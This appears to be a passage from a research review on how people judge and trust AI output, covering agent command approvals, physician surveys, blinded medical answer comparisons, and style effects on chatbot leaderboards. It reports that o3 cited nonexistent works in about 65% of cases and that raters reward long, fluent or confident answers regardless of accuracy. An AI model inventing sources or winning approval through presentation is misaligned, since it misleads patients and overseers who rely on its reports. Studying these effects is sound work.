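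If the same people would approve 97% of safe commands and 86% of dangerous ones, an approval would multiply the odds that a command was safe by only about 1.1 (0.97 / 0.86). The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than ordinary users. Anthropic was also making a case for replacing the requests with an automatic check. Even so, the decline within sessions is hard to explain unless people were paying less attention.

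Users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those the agent proposed before starting work. A plan describes what the agent will do and why, so rejecting one is better evidence of a mismatch with what the user wants than refusing to let the agent run a single command. Some rejections, though, may just be requests for a small change.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new sessions on most individual and team subscriptions. Usage records after that date will probably show people giving the agent more autonomy, even if they trust it no more than before.

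### Physicians who want the final say

The company Sermo surveyed 116 US clinicians, including nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who answered within five hours on 30 July 2026. Its article, *AI Is Moving Faster Than Healthcare Can Keep Up*, reports that 99% agreed that physicians should keep final authority over recommendations made with AI. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports that "not a single physician" in a Sermo survey wanted AI to manage routine clinical decisions without oversight, but that result does not appear in Sermo's article.

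Sermo's respondents were more divided on whether patients should ever receive AI recommendations that no physician had reviewed. While 42% said a physician should always review them, 49% would allow exceptions for low-risk or very specific cases, and 9% would allow unreviewed recommendations in most situations. So 58% accepted some unreviewed advice, although nearly everyone wanted physicians to keep final authority.

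In blinded studies, such as the one by Yan and colleagues, physicians compare answers. A physician could rank an AI's plan first and still refuse to let that AI treat patients without supervision.

She could even prefer the AI to her colleagues and still want the final say. Suppose she reads two unsigned plans for each of 100 patients, one by an AI and one by a colleague, and prefers the AI's plan for 70 of them. If she had to delegate all 100 patients to either the AI or the colleague, she would choose the AI and get the plan she prefers for 70. If she keeps the final say, she can use her colleague's plan for the other 30 and get the plan she prefers for all 100.

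Her position makes sense only if she has time to read the plans and usually picks the better one. The investor Vinod Khosla, the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel and their coauthors dispute the second condition. In a 2026 article in the medical journal JAMA, they argue that AI alone could outperform physicians who use AI, according to EMARKETER. If they are right, giving her the final say would make care worse, even though she preferred every plan she chose.

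Physicians may also keep control because they fear blame, which a blinded rater doesn't face. When Sermo asked who should be accountable if AI medical advice causes harm, 29% said regulators and 27% said physicians. The American Medical Association's *Physician AI Sentiment Report* (2026) lists clear rules on liability for errors among physicians' top priorities for regulation, and found that 85% want to be consulted about, or responsible for, bringing AI into their practice. That survey covered 1,692 physicians, according to The ASCO Post's *AMA Survey Finds Rapid Growth in Physician AI Adoption*, so it is a much more reliable guide to the profession than Sermo's.

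Sermo did not name a particular system in its question about final authority, so the 99% who agreed were not judging any system's alignment.

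## What raters reward when physicians and models are compared blind

Nearly all the clinicians in Sermo's survey wanted physicians to keep the final say over AI recommendations. But when researchers hide who wrote two answers and ask which is better, physicians and patients usually pick the AI's. The AI answers have mostly been longer and warmer, so it is hard to tell whether raters preferred the medical judgment or the writing.

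### Long replies against short ones

In 2023, Ayers and colleagues took 195 questions that patients had posted on a public forum and compared physicians' existing replies with answers from ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5. Clinicians who didn't know who had written each reply preferred ChatGPT's in 78.6% of evaluations, according to *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review by Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026). The clinicians rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's replies as empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'. ChatGPT's replies averaged 211 words, and the physicians' averaged 52.

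A physician who types 52 words to a stranger on a forum is probably not giving her best answer. The evaluators also did not check the replies for factual errors, as Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, so nobody knows whether the replies they preferred were more accurate.

*Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023) reports that raters preferred answers from Med-PaLM 2, a Google model adapted for medicine, to physicians' answers on several measures that bear on content, including factuality, medical reasoning and likelihood of harm. The model's answers were also longer on average. The effect of length is hard to separate from the effect of content, because a longer answer has more room for the facts and warnings that raters were looking for.

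Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, looked at what the extra words contained. Trained students scored both sets of replies to 65 of the 2023 study's questions for 13 features, without being told that AI was involved. ChatGPT's replies contained more reassurance, more validation of the patient's feelings, clearer steps and more medical information, but the same amount of jargon.

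The physicians' replies differed most from ChatGPT's in how rushed they seemed, averaging 2.42 on a scale from 1 to 3 while ChatGPT's averaged 1.11. In standard deviations, this gap was more than twice as large as the gap in validating feelings and four times as large as the gap in reassurance. The coded features accounted for 62% of the variation in how empathetic the physicians' replies seemed to readers.

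Those readers were 1,454 members of the US public. Each read one question as if they had asked it, then one reply. They rated ChatGPT's replies as better, more empathetic and more trustworthy. Its replies scored 0.82 points higher than the physicians' on a five-point trust scale, and the lead was the same size whether readers believed a physician or a chatbot had written them, so the difference came from the text itself. But the replies differed in medical content as well as in tone and haste, and readers rated how much they trusted a reply, not whether they would let its author decide anything.

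### Other raters, similar results

Researchers have since made similar comparisons with other raters. *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions* (Brooks, Blankson and colleagues, 2026) reports how 52 physicians, mostly in North America, Africa and Asia, ranked physicians' forum replies against answers from GPT-4 and Meta AI. *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses* (Vedder, Blank and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers that GPT-4o and two specialists in weight-loss surgery gave to the same 200 patient questions. *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication* (Schulz, Adämmer and colleagues, 2026) compares one reply by a physiotherapist with one by ChatGPT-4.

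| Study | Raters | What they judged | Length, human and AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ayers and colleagues | Clinicians | Which reply they preferred | 52 and 211 words | AI preferred in 79% of evaluations |
| Brooks and colleagues | 52 physicians | Which reply most appropriately answered the question | Not matched | GPT-4 beat the physician in 78% of pairings |
| Vedder and colleagues | 189 patients | Which answer they preferred | 262 and 607 characters | 65% preferred the AI, 19% the specialists |
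| Schulz and colleagues | 224 members of the public | Empathy and ease of understanding | 55 and 290 words | 86% rated the AI as more empathetic |

The physicians surveyed by Brooks and colleagues ranked both chatbots above other physicians. The chatbots came from different companies, so the physicians were probably responding to something that chatbots' answers have in common, not to anything particular to GPT-4. The researchers also chose the human replies with some care, drawing them from recent replies that forum users had rated highly. But more than half of the surveyed physicians had practiced for less than five years, and the invitation had told participants that the study compared physicians with AI.

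In the weight-loss study, patients rated the two sets of answers almost equally clear (4.8 out of 5 for GPT-4o and 4.6 for the specialists). GPT-4o's lead was much larger for completeness (4.5 to 3.4) and empathy (4.1 to 3.2). A third specialist, who didn't know which answers were GPT-4o's, found both sets about equally accurate. He corrected 13 of GPT-4o's 200 answers and 9 of the specialists', and judged one of GPT-4o's potentially dangerous because it left out critical information. He also gave GPT-4o more top marks for overall quality on the easy and medium questions. The patients' preference may therefore have been reasonable, but greater accuracy doesn't seem to explain it.

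The specialists spent a little over a minute on each answer. Their answers averaged 162 characters for easy questions and 345 for hard ones. Patients' ratings of their empathy rose from 3.0 for easy questions to 3.3 for hard ones, and ratings of completeness rose from 3.3 to 3.6. This doesn't prove that length made the specialists seem kinder, because they may also have taken more care with harder questions. GPT-4o also wrote more for harder questions, but its ratings hardly changed, perhaps because its answers to easy questions were already long enough.

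The physiotherapist in the German study wrote two short paragraphs recommending a back-care programme. ChatGPT wrote three numbered sections with eight bullet points and instructions for particular exercises. Everyone saw the physiotherapist's reply first. Participants favoured the AI's reply by nearly the same margin on empathy and ease of understanding, and 73% found it more respectful. Such similar results across different qualities suggest a halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises every rating. But three other physiotherapists also thought the AI's reply was more accurate and much more complete, so it may simply have been better. The study used only one question and one human author, so it can't show which explanation is right.

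Richter and colleagues pooled four studies and found that raters scored AI answers about one standard deviation higher than physicians' answers for empathy. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI answer would outscore a randomly chosen physician's answer about 76% of the time. The true average difference could plausibly be less than half that size, and individual results vary a lot. Among 1,133 people with multiple sclerosis, ChatGPT's lead was only 1.38 points on a scale from 10 to 50, and patients were about equally satisfied with ChatGPT's and the neurologists' answers. None of the ten studies in the review measured trust directly.

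### When the physicians win

Krichevsky and colleagues got the opposite result at a drug information service in Hannover, Germany, where hospital staff send questions about medication. They took 70 consecutive questions from 2023, nearly all about particular patients, and gave them in German to ChatGPT 3.5, the free version at the time. Three physicians with different levels of experience then compared its answers with the service's. Each physician's median rating for quality of information was 5 out of 5 for the service's answers and 2 for ChatGPT's.

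| Evaluator's experience | Preferred the physicians' answer | Found an error in the physicians' answers | Found an error in ChatGPT's answers | Median language rating, physicians and ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 98.6% | 5.7% | 45.7% | 5 and 4 |
| 4 years | 97.1% | 7.1% | 32.9% | 5 and 5 |
| 23 years | 100% | 17.1% | 55.7% | 4 and 3 |

ChatGPT's answers were again longer, with a median of 186 words to the physicians' 77, but this time the length didn't help. Some of its mistakes were obvious to anyone who knew the drugs. It described Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller, and tazobactam, which doctors give alongside an antibiotic, as a sedative. The physicians' most serious errors were omissions, such as failing to mention a raised risk of bleeding.

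Two of the three evaluators also rated the physicians' language higher, so the physicians were ahead on style as well as accuracy, and these ratings don't establish that experts see through style and reward accuracy. The evaluator with four years' experience is the most informative, since he gave both sides the same median rating for language and still preferred the physicians' answer to 68 of the 70 questions. He found factual errors in only a third of ChatGPT's answers, so something else must have decided many of his choices, perhaps how well an answer fitted the patient.

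He may also have been reacting to the fact that ChatGPT wrote the answers. The three evaluators, who also co-wrote the paper, identified ChatGPT's answers at least 98.6% of the time, so the blinding had failed. An error rate for the free chatbot of 2023 is also weak evidence about later systems.

The human answers were also much stronger than forum replies. At the Hannover service, a team drafts each answer and a senior physician approves it, which typically takes 30 minutes to two hours. The difference between this study and the others could therefore come from the raters' expertise, the difficulty of the questions or the physicians' effort.

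The review by Richter and colleagues includes two more exceptions. When evaluators in China compared answers to questions about autism, they chose the physicians' answers 47% of the time, ChatGPT's 35%, and a Chinese chatbot's the rest. They found the physicians' answers more useful than ChatGPT's, even though they rated ChatGPT's as the most empathetic. For questions about inflammatory bowel disease, ChatGPT and the specialists scored almost the same for empathy (3.98 and 3.95 out of 5).

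Raters who can't spot errors are less likely to mark them down. In a German study in the same review, physicians judged a few of ChatGPT's answers to be potentially harmful, but patients couldn't tell which ones. The patients weren't necessarily wrong to prefer ChatGPT overall, since the physicians also rated its answers as more correct than the human experts' and found fewer harmful suggestions in them. The two groups' ratings happened to agree on average, but relying on their own ratings would not have protected patients from the few potentially harmful answers.

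### Matching length and effort

Nov, Singh and Mann (2023), in *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, controlled for answer length by asking ChatGPT to use about as many words as the human had. They showed 392 people ten answers, told them that half came from a chatbot, and paid them for guessing correctly which ones. People were right about 65% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The evaluators in Hannover did much better, though they were physicians who saw both answers side by side. Length may help people identify a chatbot's answers, in which case uneven lengths weaken the blinding as well as the comparison.

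Nov and colleagues asked people how far they would trust health chatbots in general, but not which answers they preferred. Trust averaged 3.94 out of 5 for matters such as scheduling and 2.89 for treatment advice. People who struggled to tell a chatbot's medical answers from a human's were still reluctant to trust chatbots with treatment.

In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit et al., 2026), five hospital physicians in Israel submitted 25 dilemmas from their own practice and received four unsigned answers to each, standardised in length, layout and style. Three came from AI systems (GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and the medical tool OpenEvidence) and one from a researcher trained to review medical literature. The median overall rating was 4 out of 5 for both the AI and the human answers.

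The human answers scored higher for reliability, clarity and new information. These leads are weak evidence, because the researchers compared eight ratings and none of the differences remained statistically significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. But the study showed no sign of the large advantage that AI had in other studies. Matching the format may not explain this, because the raters were physicians asking about difficult cases, and the human answers came from non-physicians trained for the task.

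The ratings also had little to do with the quality of the evidence behind the answers. The physicians were about as satisfied with o1 as with OpenEvidence, although about 65% of the works o1 cited did not exist and OpenEvidence invented none. This suggests that satisfaction can stay high whether or not the references are real. The physicians had given the AI systems the same median rating earlier, when they used them openly on 25 other dilemmas. Comparing the two ratings isn't a clean test of blinding, because the dilemmas changed and the physicians had asked the earlier questions themselves.

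Kokita, Haruna and colleagues (2026) made the most careful attempt to match human effort in *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*. They wrote three scenarios about dying patients in intensive care, with 15 questions from patients or relatives. Experienced intensive-care physicians wrote one set of answers, GPT-5 wrote another, and different physicians revised GPT-5's drafts to produce a third. The researchers told the physicians what information to cover and asked for empathy. They prompted GPT-5 to give medically sound, empathetic answers. Fifteen physicians, 15 nurses and 15 people from outside healthcare then rated every answer.

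| Median rating out of 5 | Physician alone | GPT-5 alone | Physician revising GPT-5's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical validity, rated by health professionals | 3.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Empathy, rated by health professionals | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Empathy, rated by others | 3.0 | 3.3 | 4.1 |

In the main analysis, the physicians and GPT-5 did not differ clearly on any of the three ratings. The physicians also wrote longer answers than GPT-5, with a median of 336 characters against 234, which reversed the usual difference. Their longer answers do not seem to explain their better showing, because length was not related to the ratings within this study and adjusting for it changed little. The instructions to be thorough and kind may have mattered more than length.

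Raters clearly preferred the revised drafts, but this doesn't prove that GPT-5's contribution made them better. Revising an answer could improve it no matter who wrote the first draft. To find out, the researchers would also need answers that one physician drafted and another revised.

Health professionals who gave an answer one more point for empathy also tended to give it 0.3 to 0.4 more points for medical validity. Perhaps the writers who were considerate towards families were also careful about the medicine, or perhaps a kind tone made the medicine seem sounder. The raters agreed very little with each other about which answers were medically valid, so tone could easily have influenced their ratings.

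### Choosing between treatment plans

Most of these answers explain something to a patient. *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* by Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) comes closer to delegation because its answers contained treatment decisions. The researchers trained a small medical model on more than 8,000 records from a hospital in China. Given a patient's history and test results, the model had to diagnose the problem, choose a type of fertility treatment, choose a way to stimulate the ovaries and set the starting dose.

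They trained two main versions. The fine-tuned version learned to imitate the recorded decisions together with written reasoning. The further-optimised version also went through reinforcement learning, in which it produced several answers for each patient and became more likely to give those closer to the recorded decisions. The reward did not depend on the reasoning.

The extra training raised average accuracy on the main decisions only slightly, from 76.7% to 77.1%. Accuracy rose more in choosing the type of treatment (from 73.8% to 76.5%) and fell slightly in choosing how to stimulate the ovaries. Physicians found irrelevant or invented statements in fewer of the further-optimised model's answers (15.0% compared with 18.6%).

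Yet when fertility specialists picked the best of three unsigned answers in each of 100 cases, they chose the fine-tuned model 51.2% of the time, the further-optimised model 26.2% and the original treatment plan 22.7%. They also rated the fine-tuned model higher for its reasoning and the feasibility of its plans. Liu and colleagues conclude that optimising a model for correct decisions can reduce physicians' trust in it, because physicians care how the model reaches its decisions.

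The size of the win exaggerates how much better the specialists thought the fine-tuned model was. On average, they rated it 4.17 for reasoning, compared with 4.08 for the further-optimised model, and 4.21 for feasibility, compared with 4.09. Asking people to pick a single winner turns small differences into large ones, because an answer that was slightly better in every case would win 100% of the time.

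The specialists chose the original plans least often, even though the accuracy scores measured agreement with those plans. Perhaps the plans were often not the best ones available, which would make the accuracy scores a poor measure of good treatment. Alternatively, the specialists may have been choosing the best explanation rather than the best plan. The hospital's records held decisions without full written reasoning, and another language model had written most of the reasoning used in training, so the human option was a weak test of how well a physician could explain and defend a plan.

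The researchers also did not compare how patients fared under the different plans. The specialists' choices are good evidence that they liked the fine-tuned model's answers, but much weaker evidence that patients would be better off if the model made the decisions.

### Completeness and empathy as real qualities

One could object that all this treats good communication as a trick. Patients need complete answers, and someone told only to join a back-care programme still doesn't know which exercises to do tonight. Ruben and colleagues note that many studies have linked empathetic communication to better experiences and better health for patients. On a length scale where 3 was ideal, patients in the weight-loss study rated GPT-4o's answers as a little too long (3.4) and the specialists' as too short (2.4), so they weren't simply rewarding length.

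This objection is right when the job is to answer patients' messages. The delegator then mostly wants a clear, complete and kind reply, and a blinded rating measures that fairly directly. If the patients in that study wanted written replies about their diet after surgery, their preference for GPT-4o was a good reason to let it write the drafts, provided that someone caught the occasional dangerous omission.

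Completeness is a less persuasive reason to prefer an answer when the job is to decide. Suppose two physicians would both stop a patient's medication, and one explains why in 50 words while the other takes 200. The longer explanation is more useful to the patient, but the decision is the same, and preferring that explanation doesn't indicate what either physician would do for someone else. A written answer can also be less complete than the thinking behind it, since a hurried physician may consider everything and type only the conclusion.

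Empathy is a little more informative, because a delegate that mentions a patient's fear of surgery has at least registered it. But a chatbot can say it understands her fear without giving it any weight, for example if it recommends surgery to everyone.

### Separating the decision from its presentation

Many studies don't reliably blind their raters. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* covers 142 studies in which people judged medical language models. Only 29% explicitly mentioned blinded evaluation, and 56% gave no information about blinding. But better blinding wouldn't solve the main problem, because raters would still see the length and tone of the answers.

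Future comparisons also need to ask raters which author they would let decide. Raters in these studies said only which answer was better, more appropriate or more satisfying. The physicians in the study by Yan and colleagues did say whose clinical decisions they were willing to adopt, but they were comparing AI systems with each other. Most raters also saw a single written answer to each question, which can't show how its author would respond to new information. In the bowel disease study, ChatGPT 3.5 did about as well as specialists overall but worse on excerpts from longer consultations. Later versions may do better.

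To separate content from style, researchers could write each author's advice in both authors' styles. Suppose raters then gave these average scores out of 5:

| | In the physician's style | In the chatbot's style |
|---|---|---|
| **The physician's advice** | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| **The chatbot's advice** | 3.1 | 4.1 |

An ordinary blinded study would compare only the physician's advice in her own style (3.0) with the chatbot's advice in its own style (4.1), and report a lead of 1.1 for the chatbot. In the full table, 1.0 of this lead comes from style and only 0.1 from the advice. The rewriting must keep every fact, warning and recommendation and add none, since an added warning changes the advice. An expert who didn't know the study's purpose could check this.

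Adjusting for length statistically, as Kokita and colleagues did, is easier but less reliable. It doesn't remove differences in tone. It can also overcorrect, since some answers are longer because they contain more useful advice.

Researchers could also plant errors by giving some raters a sound answer and others the same answer with one wrong dose. If the ratings were the same, the raters were not detecting that kind of error, and their preferences would be poor evidence of accuracy. A fair comparison would also give physicians enough time and the same instructions as the AI, unless the aim is to compare a chatbot with physicians who are short of time.

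To test alignment, researchers should plant a difference in priorities, as in the two plans for a dying patient that differ only in which values come first. The rater would then choose which author should decide the next case, without seeing what either would do, and the researchers would check whether that author decided as the rater would have wanted.

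## Whether trust follows accuracy or confident, fluent presentation

Few of the blinded comparisons checked whether the answer each rater preferred was also correct. Yan and colleagues did, so they could test more directly what physicians' trust depends on.

### Which answers physicians would adopt

The 315 cases came mostly from medical exams and textbooks, and each had an image and a single reference answer. For each case, one of three physicians ranked three unlabeled outputs by how willing the physician was to adopt them. Two outputs came from OpenAI's o3, one with tools such as literature search and one without, and the third came from the older GPT-4o. Another language model marked an output as correct if it contained the reference answer. Even though the models could name up to five answers per case, o3 was correct in only 35% of cases with tools and 22% without.

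| | Right outputs ranked first | Wrong outputs ranked first | Share of first-ranked outputs that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o3 with tools** | 105 of 110 (95%) | 49 of 205 (24%) | 68% |
| **o3 without tools** | 33 of 70 (47%) | 67 of 245 (27%) | 33% |

For both versions, an output the physicians ranked first was more likely to be right than that version's average output. The gap between 68% and 33% arises partly because o3 was right less often without tools. If a first place had been equally good evidence for both versions, about 53% of the first-ranked outputs without tools would have been right.

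Yan and colleagues count it as "aversion" when a physician doesn't rank a correct output first. The rate was 5% with tools and 53% without. The 53% is partly an artefact, because only one of the three outputs can come first. Suppose both versions of o3 recommend verapamil for the woman with asthma. If the physician ranks the version with tools first and the other second, the study records an aversion to a plan the physician may have been happy with. The over-reliance figures have a similar flaw, since one output had to come first even when all three were wrong.

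A fairer estimate uses only the cases in which at least one version of o3 was right. There were at most 180 of these (110 + 70, if the versions were never right about the same case). The physicians ranked a right output from o3 first in 138 of them (105 + 33), or at least 77%. This is good evidence that their trust followed accuracy, at least on exam questions that physicians can often answer themselves.

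The physicians' judgments of the models' reasoning were much less closely tied to accuracy. They preferred the reasoning of o3 with tools in 265 of the 315 cases. Only 110 of its outputs were right, so in at least 155 of those 265 cases (58%) the preferred reasoning led to a wrong answer. A physician can sensibly prefer the better of two arguments that both reach wrong answers, but that preference is poor evidence that the conclusion is right. Yan and colleagues attribute 119 of the 265 preferences mainly to citations of literature or guidelines. But the physicians didn't accept citations uncritically. In 15 of the 50 cases where they rejected the reasoning, the model had found evidence but misapplied it.

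The wording of the questions also affects what these results mean. Physicians were asked to consider which model's reasoning "closely aligns with my diagnostic deduction process", so resemblance to the rater counted as a reason for trust. For the final decisions, they were asked to consider whether an output was persuasive and comprehensive enough to change their minds. A model could therefore score well by reasoning like the physician or by being persuasive, as well as by being right.

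### Changing an answer after reading the AI's

In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) recruited 162 people online who reported medical training or clinical experience. Participants answered questions from the US medical licensing exam, read an analysis by one of eight language models, and could then revise their answers. Over 939 trials, their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%.

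Cheng and colleagues worry about what they call rhetorical misalignment, where an AI's wording leads people to make worse decisions than the same information should allow. Averaged across the models, participants swapped a right answer for a wrong one in 2.81% of trials. But they lost more by ignoring good advice. When they started with a wrong answer and the model had the right one, they switched to the right answer only 36% of the time. The models were right in 65% of trials, so participants would have done better by copying them every time.

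In 19 trials, people gave up a right answer after reading an AI analysis that reached the same answer. These trials make up roughly 70% of the harmful changes, so wrong AI answers can't be the main cause. Something else in the analyses may have misled people, or people may have misread the analyses. In one example, a patient had a build-up of earwax but reported hearing well. The AI mentioned that the wax might be causing hearing loss the patient hadn't noticed, and a participant who had started with the right answer abandoned it.

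This part of the study can't separate wording from content, because each model chose both which facts to mention and how to phrase them. The possibility of unnoticed hearing loss might have worried the participant however the AI phrased it. Participants' own explanations don't settle the question either. In 59% of the coded explanations, people deferred to the AI as a reliable or expert source. Cheng and colleagues link this to authority bias, but it is sensible to defer to a source that is usually right.

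How often people changed their answers was only loosely related to the model's accuracy. They changed their answers in 30% of trials with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was right 93% of the time, and in 31% of trials with a small model that was right half the time. People made no harmful changes after reading Gemini's analysis, but they made harmful changes in 6.6% of trials with the small model. These comparisons are rough because each model had only about 120 trials on average.

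To isolate the effect of wording, Cheng and colleagues had each model present the same set of medical claims. This time they simulated the readers by prompting a language model either to weigh evidence carefully or to show common human biases. The two simulated readers were about equally accurate when the five larger models did the writing, but the biased reader was 3 to 6 points less accurate than the careful one when the three smaller models did.

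Wording can therefore mislead a reader instructed to be biased, but this is weak evidence about people. The careful reader also did worse with the smaller models' texts (75% to 80% right, compared with 85% to 94%), so those models may have changed some of the content as well as the wording.

### Sounding sure

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people, mostly in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, to judge 15 pieces of chatbot advice about problems such as chest pain and heartburn. Ten were accurate and five were not. Some had a confident tone and others a tentative one. Accuracy had by far the largest effect, with trust about two points lower on a seven-point scale for inaccurate advice. Averaging their results by scenario gives people's willingness to follow each kind of advice:

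| Average willingness to follow, out of 7 | Confident wording | Tentative wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate advice** | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| **Inaccurate advice** | 2.6 | 3.7 |

Tone made no difference to people's willingness to follow accurate advice, but they were less willing to follow inaccurate advice when it was confident. However, there were only two or three inaccurate scenarios for each tone, and the advice differed in more than tone. One confident reply told someone with heartburn to "just ignore it" because heartburn is never dangerous, and only 11% of people thought this was accurate. A tentative reply said that a headache with disturbed vision was "probably just eye strain or dehydration", and 36% thought that was accurate. The tentative advice may have been more convincing because its claim was more plausible.

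The tentative wording also didn't make the chatbot sound less confident. People rated how confident it sounded at 5.0 out of 7 for the tentative replies and 4.9 for the confident ones. On the same scale, accurate replies scored 5.4 and inaccurate ones 4.0, so people may have heard confidence mainly in advice they already agreed with. The study shows that people often noticed fairly blatant errors, but it provides little evidence about what happens when one chatbot clearly sounds surer than another. Denecke and Gabarron also judged the accuracy of the advice themselves, without checking it with a clinician, and showed everyone the scenarios in the same order.

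*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested much plainer differences in certainty. The researchers had language models answer exam and trivia questions, then explain each answer, starting with a phrase such as "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Participants estimated the probability that the answer was right. For all three models, their estimates fell sharply as the stated certainty fell.

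Responding to stated certainty is reasonable if the certainty is informative. A language model's internal probabilities separate its right answers from its wrong ones fairly well, but its usual explanations don't convey this to the reader. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A confident tone is therefore more than a surface cue only when a chatbot reserves it for answers that are likely to be right.

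### Longer explanations and clearer writing

Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest version gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. People were more confident in an answer when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at spotting wrong answers.

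The researchers measured how well people told right answers from wrong ones by calculating the chance that someone would rate a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The figure was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference that could easily be chance. So the extra words raised people's confidence equally in right and wrong answers.

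Length can't explain the results of Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*. They compared doctors' replies on a health website with answers from GPT-3, an early language model, and all were about 40 to 47 words long on average. Four physicians had sorted GPT-3's answers by accuracy. Members of the public who didn't know the sources rated how far they trusted each reply, with these averages out of 5:

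- 4.26 for GPT-3's more accurate answers
- 4.06 for its less accurate answers
- 3.85 for the doctors' replies

The less accurate answers could have scored higher than the doctors' by chance, but the public clearly didn't mark them down much, perhaps partly because they were easier to follow. People rated their understanding of the less accurate answers at 4.48 out of 5, compared with 3.97 for the doctors' replies, some of which contained typing errors and broken sentences.

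The less accurate answers may not have been as bad as the paper's title suggests. An answer could be classed as less accurate if most of the four physicians were merely unsure about it. At least three of the four knew that an AI had written the answers. When six other physicians rated GPT-3's answers and the doctors' replies without knowing the sources, they found no significant difference in accuracy. So Shekar and colleagues show that the public paid little attention to differences the first physicians had noticed, but they don't show that the public trusted clearly bad advice.

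### When people can tell right from wrong

The measure that Steyvers and colleagues used allows a rough comparison of these studies. The figures for Denecke and Gabarron and for Shekar and colleagues are estimates from published averages, assuming ratings follow a bell curve. The figures for Yan and colleagues compare outputs that came first with outputs that didn't, counting ties as half.

| Study | Who judged | Chance that a right answer earned more trust than a wrong one |
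|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues, o3 with tools | Physicians | 86% |
| Yan and colleagues, o3 without tools | Physicians | 60% |
| Denecke and Gabarron | Public | about 83% |
| Steyvers and colleagues, ordinary explanations | Public | 59% to 60% |
| Shekar and colleagues | Public | about 56% |

The figure for o3 without tools is probably too low, because its right answers were often compared with right answers from the other version. Trust followed accuracy best when people had some way of recognising an error. Physicians could work through an exam case, and most people know that a child's high fever can be serious. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants mostly lacked the knowledge to judge the answers and had little to go on except how the explanation sounded. When they overruled the model on a multiple-choice question, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was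 right 39% of the time.

This is at most a likely explanation, because the studies differ in many other ways. But it fits the dispute over training on approval, where results also depended on whether raters could check the work.

Someone who delegates a decision about values is in some respects an expert, since she knows what she cares about. A woman who reads a care plan for her dying father can often tell whether it puts comfort or survival first, even if she can't check the doses. This helps her judge the plans she reads, but if they are clearly written, she may also become more confident in the ones she never sees.

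### Taking style out of a leaderboard

Preference leaderboards, often called arenas, have collected far more votes than any of these experiments. On these sites, a user asks a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The operators rank the AI models from these votes using the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength and predicts the winner of a pair from the difference in their strengths.

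Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added style to this calculation for the Chatbot Arena leaderboard in August 2024, as they explain in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. With style included,

log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + style weight × style difference

There is a separate style term for length and for each of three kinds of formatting: headings, bold text and lists. The length difference is relative:

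length difference = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by only 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. The researchers then rescale the differences so that the style weights are comparable.

According to *RSI Arena* (2026), the leaderboard's published weight for length in 2024 was 0.249. Suppose two models are equally good in every other way, but one's answers are longer by one standard deviation of this measure. Its odds of winning rise by a factor of e^0.249, or about 1.28, so it wins 56% of votes. An ordinary ranking would put it about 43 points ahead on the usual scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds. With the style term included, the two models tie. The calculation can separate length from strength because no model writes the longer answer every time.

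Adjusting for style changed the ranking noticeably. The small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length mattered much more than formatting. Style control became the leaderboard's default view in May 2025.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, tried a broader adjustment that added measures such as readability and variety of vocabulary. They used 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. With other factors held constant, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning. The same difference in length was associated with 8% higher odds, and in variety of vocabulary with 17%. The full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking.

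Zilinskas and colleagues found no sign that removing the effect of style brings the ranking closer to independent tests of ability, as it should if style were mostly a distraction. For the 38 models they matched to a broad index of benchmark results, the index had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the ordinary ranking, 0.70 with a ranking adjusted for formatting, and 0.64 with the fully adjusted one. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation slightly on all seven sets of tests, though each drop could be chance.

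One explanation is that more capable models also tend to organise their answers better, so the adjustment removes some real quality along with superficial style. The comparison is also incomplete, because the researchers had no broad index result for GPT-5.3, which style control moved from 47th place to first on the arena's live site. These tests measure ability, so even a perfect match would not show whether a model shares its users' aims.

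People may rely less on formatting as they get to know a model's answers. In the full analysis by Zilinskas and colleagues, more bold text went with 16% higher odds of winning when people voted after one exchange, but only 3% higher odds when they voted after several. For more varied vocabulary, the figures were 16% and 14%. But users chose whether to continue a conversation, so the two sets of votes may have come from different kinds of people asking different kinds of questions.

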